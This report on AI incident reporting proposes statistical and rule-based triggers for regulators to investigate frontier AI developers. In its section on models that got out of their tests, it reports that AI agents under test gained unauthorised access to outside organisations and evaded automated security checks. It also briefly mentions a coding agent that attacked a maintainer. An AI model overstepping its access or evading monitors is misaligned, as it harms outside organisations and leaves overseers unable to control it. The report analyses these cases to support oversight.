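The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The auditors may find incidents that a company would otherwise miss. But a voluntary accord can't give a regulator the legal power to demand records from a company that refuses to share them.

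### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Rules like these can look complete on paper and still miss the incidents they exist to catch. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote their own set of rules for deciding when an incident needs an international response and applied it to ten cases. The rules put eight criteria in order:

1. Was AI a cause?
2. Does the incident fall outside the rules' scope, as military uses might?
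3. Does it involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, stolen weights or loss of the developer's control? If so, escalate at once.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. Has harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it take international coordination?
7. Has one country suffered irreversible harm that affects others?
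8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness other systems may share?

Each case ends in one of three outcomes. "Escalate" calls for international coordination, "alert" for sharing information, and "discard" for no international response.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-backed hackers using AI for espionage; sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; a network of websites that fed Russian disinformation into AI training data |
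| Alert | An exposed database at a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The five escalations in ten cases are not a detection rate, because Gomez and colleagues picked the cases to cover different kinds of risk and there was no independent verdict on which ones deserved escalation. The two Russian cases also overlap, since they share an entry in the AI Incident Database. The researchers acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently.

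Two of the escalations are hard to reconcile with the rules. The deepfake and psychological harm cases escalated because their combined severity supposedly met the fifth criterion, which requires level 4. But Gomez and colleagues also report that neither case exceeded level 3 in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions, and the scale has no way to combine categories. The team seems to have relied more on its own judgment than on the written rule to reach the result it thought was right.

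The ricin case shows another problem with using these criteria to trigger investigations. The rules excluded it at the first step because AI's role was unconfirmed. But finding out whether a chatbot helped someone make a poison is a good reason to investigate, and a trigger that required proof of causation would demand the investigation's result before it could begin.

### Four ways to miss an incident

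Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns in existing rules that cause incidents to go undetected. One is that many rules apply only after harm is confirmed. If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer may see the theft but never learn what the thief does with them. The researchers would escalate before harm is confirmed if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its consequences. International health rules already take this approach to smallpox by requiring notification of even a single case.

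The second problem comes from judging each incident separately. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues would rate a single image at level 2 or 3, but all of them together at level 4 or 5. EU financial rules deal with this by requiring firms to combine technology failures with the same root cause.

Some thresholds are hard to test in practice. For example, an engineer can't easily tell from logs whether a model has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries is easy to apply but very high. The thresholds in the EU financial rules are also numerical but cover less severe harm, such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or €100,000 in losses.

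The fourth pattern is treating a continuing harm as a series of separate events. OpenAI has estimated that some 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of serious mental distress, such as psychosis or mania. Many of these people would be ill without the chatbot, so the figure isn't a count of harms it caused. There is no start date or single event to report, so a rule based on events would be triggered either constantly or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring changes against a set tolerance, an approach discussed in the next section.

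Their reading of the statutes is mostly right, but the passage of SB 53 they cite on stolen weights comes from its whistleblower chapter, where property damage also counts. The definition that governs reports to the state counts only death or bodily injury. A theft of weights that led to $500 million in property damage and hurt nobody would therefore not be reportable as a theft of weights, so the gap is wider than they describe. The gap is narrower elsewhere, because the 50-person threshold applies only to catastrophic risks, and one injury is enough to require a report if a developer has lost control of its model.

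Deception is the only kind of incident in SB 53 that doesn't require confirmed harm. California chose this deliberately. A California Assembly analysis lists, among the changes to the bill, limiting some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm." The EU AI Act's definition generally requires harm too, but the Code of Practice softens this requirement for its signatories by including cybersecurity breaches.

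Even with better definitions, developers can report only what they can see. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, point out that some state-run influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists found them.

### Models that got out of their tests

The breach of Hugging Face was the first of several incidents to be disclosed in summer 2026. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests, and by September it had counted four such incidents. Meta and Google confirmed similar events, according to CNN and The Indian Express. This report has so far used "incident" to mean one involving a deployed system, but at least some of these models were unreleased. The difference between testing and deployment is now also the subject of a legal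 dispute.

If OpenAI's breach counts as one incident, it and Anthropic's four make five. Such breakouts can therefore happen at more than one company, but we can infer almost nothing about how often they happen, because there is no public total of comparable tests across the industry. The next table shows the rate for three hypothetical totals, using the exact 95% interval for a count of five.

| Comparable test runs | Estimated rate of breakouts | 95% interval |
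|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 6,200 to 1 in 860 |
| 1 million | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 620,000 to 1 in 86,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 62 million to 1 in 8.6 million |

Chance makes the rate uncertain by a factor of about seven, while the unknown exposure could change it by a factor of thousands. The intervals are calculated as if the incidents were independent, but Anthropic's four seem to have shared a cause. The company told its models that they were in a simulation, when a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The count is also debatable, because a regulator could treat the Hugging Face breach as one incident or as many. KQED reports that it involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

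The most useful measure of exposure would be the number of runs in which a model had a hacking task and accidental access to systems outside the test. If the model attacked a real organisation in four of 1,000 such runs at one company, the rate would be 0.4%, with an interval from about 0.1% to 1%. Ordinary test runs, in which the model had no outside access, provide little evidence of what it would do with that access.

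So the case for investigating can't yet rest on frequency, but severity gives it more support. The known harm was unauthorised access to computer systems, and when OpenAI first disclosed its breach it was unclear whether anyone's data had been taken. The same behaviour directed at a hospital could do much more harm. But the strength of this argument depends on how likely the behaviour is to recur.

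The way the breach happened is the best reason to investigate, because every copy of a system shares the same faults. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that models were escaping their test environments, so the breach was probably not a freak event. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies.

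An investigator would need to distinguish a badly isolated test environment from a model's readiness to attack real systems. The environment endangers people only when the company runs tests in it, and the company can repair it without changing the model. The model's readiness to attack could carry over into every product built on the model. Fixing the environment would not remove that danger, much as a better safety driver would not have fixed Uber's software.

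### The Commission's response

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the Commission documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On October 9 the Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

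Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as already investigating, but a spokesperson quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month, though the decision might slip to January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU.

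Requests for information were easy to justify because the companies hold most of the missing facts, including the number of test runs. A formal investigation is a larger step, since it can lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The evidence of a shared mechanism and missed warnings would probably justify one on safety grounds, but it is less certain that the law permits it.

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach therefore probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. OpenAI's account supports this reading, because the company says the main driver was an internal research model it never released.

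The Commission's best reply is that both companies also have models on the market. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may arise from developing or using them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is stronger if a released model was involved, and OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol as well as a more capable pre-release model. If the unreleased model caused nearly all the damage, the companies have the better argument on reporting, but the Commission could still ask how they assessed the risks of the models they sell.

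Article 2(8) also contains an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. An unplanned breakout fits this definition poorly, even though the models reached real organisations.

American law is no clearer. The Institute for Law & AI calls it "far from clear" whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. New York's law was not yet in force. In California, the most likely ground for reporting is deception, since the agents evaded security checks. But a prosecutor would have to show that the agents were deceiving OpenAI itself and that the episode demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

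If the exemption covers these tests, the EU could have no right to see the earliest evidence of a dangerous fault. A model that breaks out of its test environment in June may be on sale by September with that fault unfixed.

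## Setting an investigation trigger for frontier AI

The European Commission never has to investigate an AI developer, however strong the evidence. A trigger could create that obligation by specifying in advance what evidence requires an inquiry. In an inquiry, the regulator would ask for information, order the company to keep the relevant logs, and decide by a fixed date whether to open a full investigation.

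A rule that catches a stolen model may miss a thousand small losses from one bad update, or a chatbot that feeds many people's delusions. The trigger below therefore has four rules, any of which can start an inquiry. Gomez and colleagues proposed versions of three of them in their criteria for an international response. The rate rule comes from vaccine monitoring. The combination, the changes listed in the table and the numbers in the examples are new, and no regulator has tried them.

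| Rule | What starts an inquiry | Existing proposal | What the synthesis adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed events | One credible report of an event on a short list | Gomez and colleagues | Two more events and a lower standard of proof |
| Common cause | Incidents that seem to share a cause and are severe when added together | Gomez and colleagues, after EU financial rules | Pooling before anyone has confirmed the cause |
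| Rate | More reports than a tolerated rate would plausibly produce | The sequential test in Kulldorff and Silva | Its use for AI agents, with two assumptions about reporting |
| Tolerance | An abnormal change in a continuing harm | Gomez and colleagues, after bank supervision | A fixed reference level and a ceiling |

### Events that always start an inquiry

The list of triggers can start with the three events that Gomez and colleagues would escalate at once: help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of model weights, and loss of control. A regulator could add unauthorised access by an AI agent to an outside organisation's systems, and a death that records suggest an AI system contributed to. With these triggers, the breakouts of summer 2026 would have started inquiries automatically, if the law covered models in testing.

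This rule needs no exposure data or baseline, and it works after one incident. It suits events so severe that nobody would want to wait for another.

A list covers only the dangers its writers thought of, and its entries can be too vague. "Loss of control" could mean a model that copies itself to a stranger's server or an agent that once ignored an order to stop. Deaths are difficult to include because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will have talked to many people shortly before they died, even if it contributed to none of the deaths. The entry should therefore require some evidence that the chatbot contributed, such as a transcript in which it encouraged self-harm, but not proof of causation. That requirement kept the alleged ricin plot from going any further in the stress test.

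### Incidents with a common cause

If an update makes a coding agent delete backups and 300 customers each lose about $3,500, no single loss would interest a regulator, but the total would exceed $1 million. Gomez and colleagues extend the EU's financial rule on pooling incidents to AI incidents that share a technical cause, a capability or a context, with a different time window for each type of link.

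Pooling reports is most valuable across companies. If hidden instructions on web pages make agents from four developers leak private data, each developer sees only its own cases. Someone has to receive all the reports, but the EU hasn't arranged for this. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports on high-risk systems and on general-purpose models go to different authorities, and that nobody has a mandate to consolidate them.

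A regulator usually learns the cause of an incident by investigating it, which is the main objection to pooling incidents by cause beforehand. But it can pool them provisionally, using features in the first reports, such as the model version, the tool the agent was using and the kind of failure, and separate them later if the guess was wrong. It also risks pooling too many incidents under a broad category such as "the model made something up", which would cover a large share of all complaints about chatbots. A reasonable limit is to pool incidents only if a single repair could plausibly have prevented them all.

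When one failure repeats, the regulator can count the repeats both separately and as a single incident. It counts the 300 lost backups as 300 when it judges severity and as one when it runs the rate test, because that test assumes independent events.

### A rate with a stated false-alarm probability

Some systems are dangerous because they have too many unrelated failures, even though no single fault can be identified. To catch these systems, the regulator sets a tolerated rate of reported failures and uses the sequential test described earlier to judge whether reports exceed it. The test limits the chance of a false alarm however often the regulator checks, and the company knows its risk of a needless inquiry in advance.

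Dai and colleagues make a related proposal. Members of the public would report problems with a single AI system, and a condition set in advance would determine when the accumulated reports lead to action. In one of their examples, the condition is a sequential test. They contrast two American databases to explain why such a condition matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond, but as far as Dai and colleagues know, the complaints have never led to wider enforcement. The agencies that collect vaccine reports look for abnormally frequent reactions and have found real side effects that way.

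The rate rule requires the most from the regulator, who needs a tolerated rate, a measure of exposure and an estimate of the reporting fraction. If any of these is wrong, the stated false-alarm probability is wrong too. The rule also provides little information about a system with few users.

### A tolerance for continuing harms

OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week. A trigger based on the existence of such cases would always be active. Gomez and colleagues suggest basing it instead on an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of the harm. Financial firms already monitor fraud losses this way, and the Bank of England requires firms to define the point at which a disruption becomes intolerable.

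The regulator has to decide what size of change counts as abnormal, for instance a rise of 20% that lasts four weeks. Statistical significance is a poor guide to this. Under the Poisson model, chance typically moves a weekly count of 500,000 by about 700, or 0.14%, so changes far too small to matter would be statistically significant.

An investigation trigger needs a fixed reference level. If it compares each month only with the month before, a harm can grow by 3% a month without ever setting it off, even though the harm is 43% higher after a year. A ceiling on the total number of people harmed is also useful, because if the user base doubles while the rate of harm stays the same, twice as many people are harmed.

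The rate at which a chatbot responds badly to distressed users is a better candidate for the trigger than the number of such users, many of whom would be ill anyway. Mengesha and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's published tests that ChatGPT's default model gave undesired answers in about 60% of difficult conversations about self-harm until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. With 8% as the reference, a release that raised the rate back to 12% would start an inquiry.

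The objection to this rule is that it accepts the present level of harm as normal. A company can also create or hide a change in the reported number of cases by altering the classifier that counts them, so it should have to run the old and new classifiers side by side for a while. The companies don't yet measure the same things, either. OpenAI counts signs of mental illness, while Anthropic has measured "disempowerment potential", which overlaps only partly. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose agreeing on harm categories first, then setting up continuous monitoring, and only then fixing tolerances.

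### What to count as use

The choice of exposure measure can reverse a comparison of two agents' incident rates. Suppose people use agent A as an assistant for a few minutes at a time, while agent B writes software for hours at a time. Over a year, A wrongly deletes users' files 20 times and B 40 times.

| Exposure | Agent A | Agent B | Which has the higher incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 500,000 | B, by 40 times |
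| Sessions | 100 million | 10 million | B, by 20 times |
| Agent-hours | 5 million | 50 million | A, by 5 times |
| Tasks with permission to delete files | 1 million | 8 million | A, by 4 times |

The last row is the best measure here, because an agent without permission to delete files can't delete them by mistake. For self-harm, the equivalent is conversations in which users seek support, and for breakouts it is test runs in which the model could reach outside systems. The best measure is often the hardest to get. For voice-cloning fraud, Mengesha and colleagues could find only a rough proxy based on the whole population, although the number of people fraudsters target would be more informative.

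Agent-hours are a reasonable general measure when a regulator can't choose one for each hazard, but they have faults. If a new model finishes the same tasks in half the time and makes the same number of mistakes, its incident rate per hour doubles, although its users are no worse off. A company could also lower its rate by counting idle hours, or by splitting a task among 50 agents that mostly wait for each other. The definition of an agent-hour should cover only active time, and the regulator should collect at least one other measure as a check.

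### What developers publish and what they would have to supply

Sidhu and colleagues compared the published safety frameworks of 11 developers. Six clearly describe a channel for reporting problems, six describe monitoring of the model's outputs, and four describe a way for employees to escalate concerns or blow the whistle. The frameworks describe procedures but don't provide the numbers needed for a rate rule, though they don't show everything the companies do internally.

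AI companies publish figures only occasionally. OpenAI published its mental health figures in October 2025, with results for several versions of its models. As of May 2026, Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini. Gomez and colleagues describe such disclosures as snapshots, which are not enough to run a continuous test.

A regulator would have to require:

- monthly exposure in at least two units, separated by model version and by permissions such as spending money, deleting files or running code
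- the dates of each release and its share of use
- for each incident, the version, the permissions, the tools involved and how the company found out
- notice of any change in how the company looks for incidents

For the investigation itself, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used. Because the logs contain people's private conversations, there is a good argument for having the company keep them under a preservation order and send only counts to the regulator until it opens a case.

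First reports can be short. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that the reporter mark each entry as known, estimated or unknown, and add details in later reports under the same number. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly suggests asking for more supporting documents when an incident is more severe.

### A worked example

Suppose a regulator tolerates one serious incident per 10 million agent-hours. It monitors each agent until the tolerated rate would have produced 20 reports, requires at least three reports before the test can signal, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. These are the same settings used earlier for road deaths, so the test signals at the third report if the tolerated rate would have produced no more than 0.425 reports by then.

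If the company reports every incident, 0.425 expected reports take 4.25 million agent-hours. If it reports half, they take twice as long.

| Report | Signals within, if the company reports all incidents | If it reports half | If it reports a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 4.25 million hours | 8.5 million | 42.5 million |
| 4th | 7.9 million | 15.8 million | 79 million |
| 5th | 12 million | 24 million | 122 million |
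| 10th | 39 million | 78 million | 392 million |

A regulator that doesn't know what fraction of incidents the company reports can use the two outer columns for different levels of action. It investigates when the reports produce a signal assuming the company reports a tenth of incidents, and restricts the agent only when they also produce one assuming the company reports them all.

Say the third report arrives after 20 million hours. At the tolerated rate, the regulator would expect two reports by then if the company reports every incident, and 0.2 if it reports a tenth of them. Three reports are a signal only under the lower reporting rate, so the regulator investigates and has the company's logs searched. If a thorough search finds no more incidents, the total of three is unremarkable when two were expected, and the regulator can close the case. If the search finds seven more, the total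 of ten is a signal even if the search found every incident. A restriction then becomes defensible, as long as the likely harm outweighs the benefits lost by restricting the service.

Assuming full reporting limits false alarms, while assuming low reporting helps catch agents whose incidents are underreported. Missing reports can only lower the count, so the test that assumes full reporting has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm for an agent at the tolerated rate, whatever the true fraction reported. Mistaken reports or a wrong exposure figure can still push that chance above 5%. But this test misses a great deal. If an agent has ten times the tolerated rate of incidents and its developer reports a tenth of them, the reports look the same as those for an agent at the tolerated rate whose developer reports everything. The test that assumes low reporting would catch the agent with the higher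 rate after about 33 million hours on average.

The same test is hard on honest companies. If a developer reports every incident, an agent exactly at the tolerated rate would almost certainly trigger an investigation eventually, also after about 33 million hours on average. The 5% figure holds under the low assumption only if the company reports a tenth of its incidents or fewer. The regulator should acknowledge this when it publishes the rule and revise the assumed reporting fraction as soon as it has evidence.

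### Which reports to require

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose two tiers of reporting in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025). Developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, and anyone could voluntarily report lesser harms. They worry that broad duties discourage companies from taking part and overwhelm agencies with poor reports. They would start narrow and expand later, as the FDA did with Sentinel, its drug monitoring programme.

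This is sensible for the list of events, but it complicates the rate rule. Voluntary reports can rise or fall with a company's willingness to report, so the regulator can't assume that they cover a steady fraction of incidents. Any incident that counts as serious under the rate rule therefore has to be in the mandatory tier. Gailmard and colleagues recognise the related problem that it is hard to judge the size of a risk from reports without figures on use.

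Near misses are the most disputed category. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that voluntary channels generally suit near misses and early warning signs better than mandatory reports. The paper's reasons are that broad definitions could make the reports that matter hard to find, and that companies will share less with each other if sharing exposes them to a reporting duty. Members have exchanged this information under an agreement since March 2025, and the forum credits the exchange with concrete safety improvements.

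This argument has some merit, since engineers do talk more freely when no penalty follows. But the forum has shared information mainly among its own members and is still exploring how to share it with governments, so a near miss can circulate there without any regulator learning of it. Gomez and colleagues add that developers see most hazards first and have the least incentive to report them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that under voluntary reporting in healthcare, incidents went unreported and nobody could compare the data. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls it inefficient and unsafe to wait for severe failures before updating controls, but it recommends easy, protected reporting channels, which the forum could accept.

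According to Gailmard and colleagues' survey of reporting systems, US pilots and air traffic controllers must report near collisions in the air, while a separate voluntary system collects other safety concerns. AI regulators could likewise require reports of near misses only for the events on the short list, such as a failed attempt to steal model weights or a breakout that harmed nobody, and keep other reporting voluntary.

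A duty to report wouldn't have solved everything in 2026, because a company can't report signs it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI missed or failed to act on several before the Hugging Face breach.

### Keeping the rule from punishing candour

In an earlier example, company A's agents caused 50 incidents in 10 million agent-hours, and A reported 40 of them. Company B's agents caused 200 in the same number of hours, and B reported 20. Suppose the regulator tolerates 10 incidents per million agent-hours, or 100 for each company. If it assumes that both companies report a tenth of their incidents, it expects 10 reports from a company at the limit, and A's 40 look far worse than B's 20. If it knows the real reporting fractions, it expects 80 reports from A at the limit and 10 from B. A is then well within the limit, and B's 20 reports trigger an investigation.

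So the most direct remedy is to measure what fraction of incidents each company reports, and to presume a low fraction until the company allows an audit. An auditor could stage 20 incidents from its own accounts and count how many the company detects and reports. If the company reports 16, the estimated fraction is 80%, with an exact 95% interval of 56% to 94%. At the cautious figure of 56%, the third report in the worked example would count as a signal only if it came within 7.6 million hours, compared with 42.5 million for a company that refused the audit. A company that looked harder for incidents could therefore report more of them in the same number of hours before triggering a signal.

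Staged incidents may be easier to spot than real ones, so the regulator can also take incidents it hears about from customers, hospitals and journalists and check whether the company had already reported them. If the company had reported 30 of 50, it probably reports about 60% of all incidents, or somewhat less, because it is likely to notice the same incidents that outsiders do. A public reporting channel like the one Dai and colleagues propose would supply more of these cases.

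Legal protection can also encourage reporting. Gailmard and colleagues suggest shielding companies from punitive enforcement if they report promptly and openly, unless they were wilfully negligent. They cite the voluntary aviation reporting system, which protects people from some penalties, including suspension of their flying certificates, if they report. They would also offer companies benefits for reporting, such as aggregated data from the whole industry.

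Protection for companies that disclose incidents should cover fines for the incident but leave the regulator free to investigate or demand a repair. Otherwise a company could keep its immunity for a fault by reporting it every month without fixing it. The EU will soon have to take a position on this, because Anthropic disclosed its own incidents and, as Stanciuc reports, could now face a formal investigation and a fine. If the Commission fines a company more heavily for what it disclosed than for what it hid, other developers will conclude that it is safer to hide incidents.

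### Other objections

There is no agreed baseline for AI agents, but two of the four rules don't need one, and the tolerance rule can use a system's own past record as its starting point. The rate rule requires the regulator to choose and defend a tolerated rate, which is as much a political judgment about acceptable harm as a technical one. The test depends only on the tolerated rate multiplied by the fraction of incidents reported, so lowering the tolerated rate from one incident per 10 million hours to one per 20 million has the same effect as assuming that companies report half of incidents instead of all of them. The regulator can handle uncertainty about either number by using the stricter assumption to decide whether to investigate and the more lenient one to decide whether to restrict the system.

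The objection that models change within months is serious for small services but much less so for large ones. If 100,000 agents run day and night, they accumulate 2.4 million agent-hours a day. With full reporting, the test would take about four weeks on average to catch an agent with twice the tolerated rate, and less than two days for one with ten times the rate. With 2,000 agents, it would take nearly four years and about ten weeks, respectively. For small services, the regulator has to rely mainly on the list of events and on common causes. It can also count incidents from an old version against a new one, weighted by the probability that their cause remains.

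Publishing a trigger makes it easier to game. A company could describe a serious incident as a moderate one, inflate its agent-hours or settle with victims before they complain. Outsiders could also organise false complaints, a risk Dai and colleagues mention. Audits and precise definitions would limit this, but treating the trigger as a minimum is better protection. The regulator must investigate when a rule is met, and it can still open an inquiry when none is met if it records why. Secret thresholds would be harder to game, but a company couldn't check whether the regulator had followed them.

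A small agency may also have more alarms than it can handle. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, had a budget of $10 million for 2024, according to Gailmard and colleagues. The number of alarms depends heavily on how safe the agents are. If an agent causes incidents at a fifth of the tolerated rate and its developer reports half of them, it has only a 5% chance of ever setting off the low-assumption test. An agency can send a standard request for information after every alarm with little effort, and keep its investigators for the worst cases. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) calls for ways to filter out floods of spurious reports and to analyse the rest at scale. Staff should still read a random sample of what the filter rejects, because a new kind of harm may look like a spurious report.

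The regulator still needs enough staff to investigate the cases a trigger flags. The Frontier Model Forum is right that a duty to report doesn't create the capacity to respond, and NHTSA left high-priority issues waiting for months even with a scoring system. If the trigger flags more cases than staff can investigate, the regulator should publicly raise the threshold and publish the number of cases waiting, so that legislators can see how much work the budget covers.

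### What to publish and what to record

Before the first report arrives, the regulator should publish:

- the list of events, with definitions and examples of what falls outside them
- the severity at which pooled incidents start an inquiry
- the tolerated rate, the unit of exposure, the length of monitoring, the minimum number of reports and the critical value
- the reporting fractions it will assume, and how a company can earn a higher one
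- the tolerance for each continuing harm and its reference level
- the action that follows each kind of signal, and the deadline for it
- a date for reviewing the rules, with changes applying only to later reports

At each decision, the regulator should record which reports it counted, which it excluded and why, the exposure and model versions at that date, and the test result under each reporting fraction. It should also record the action it chose, the milder and stronger ones it rejected, and what new evidence would change the decision.

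Decisions to do nothing need the same record. Otherwise nobody can later compare the alarms that the regulator dismissed with the incidents that followed.
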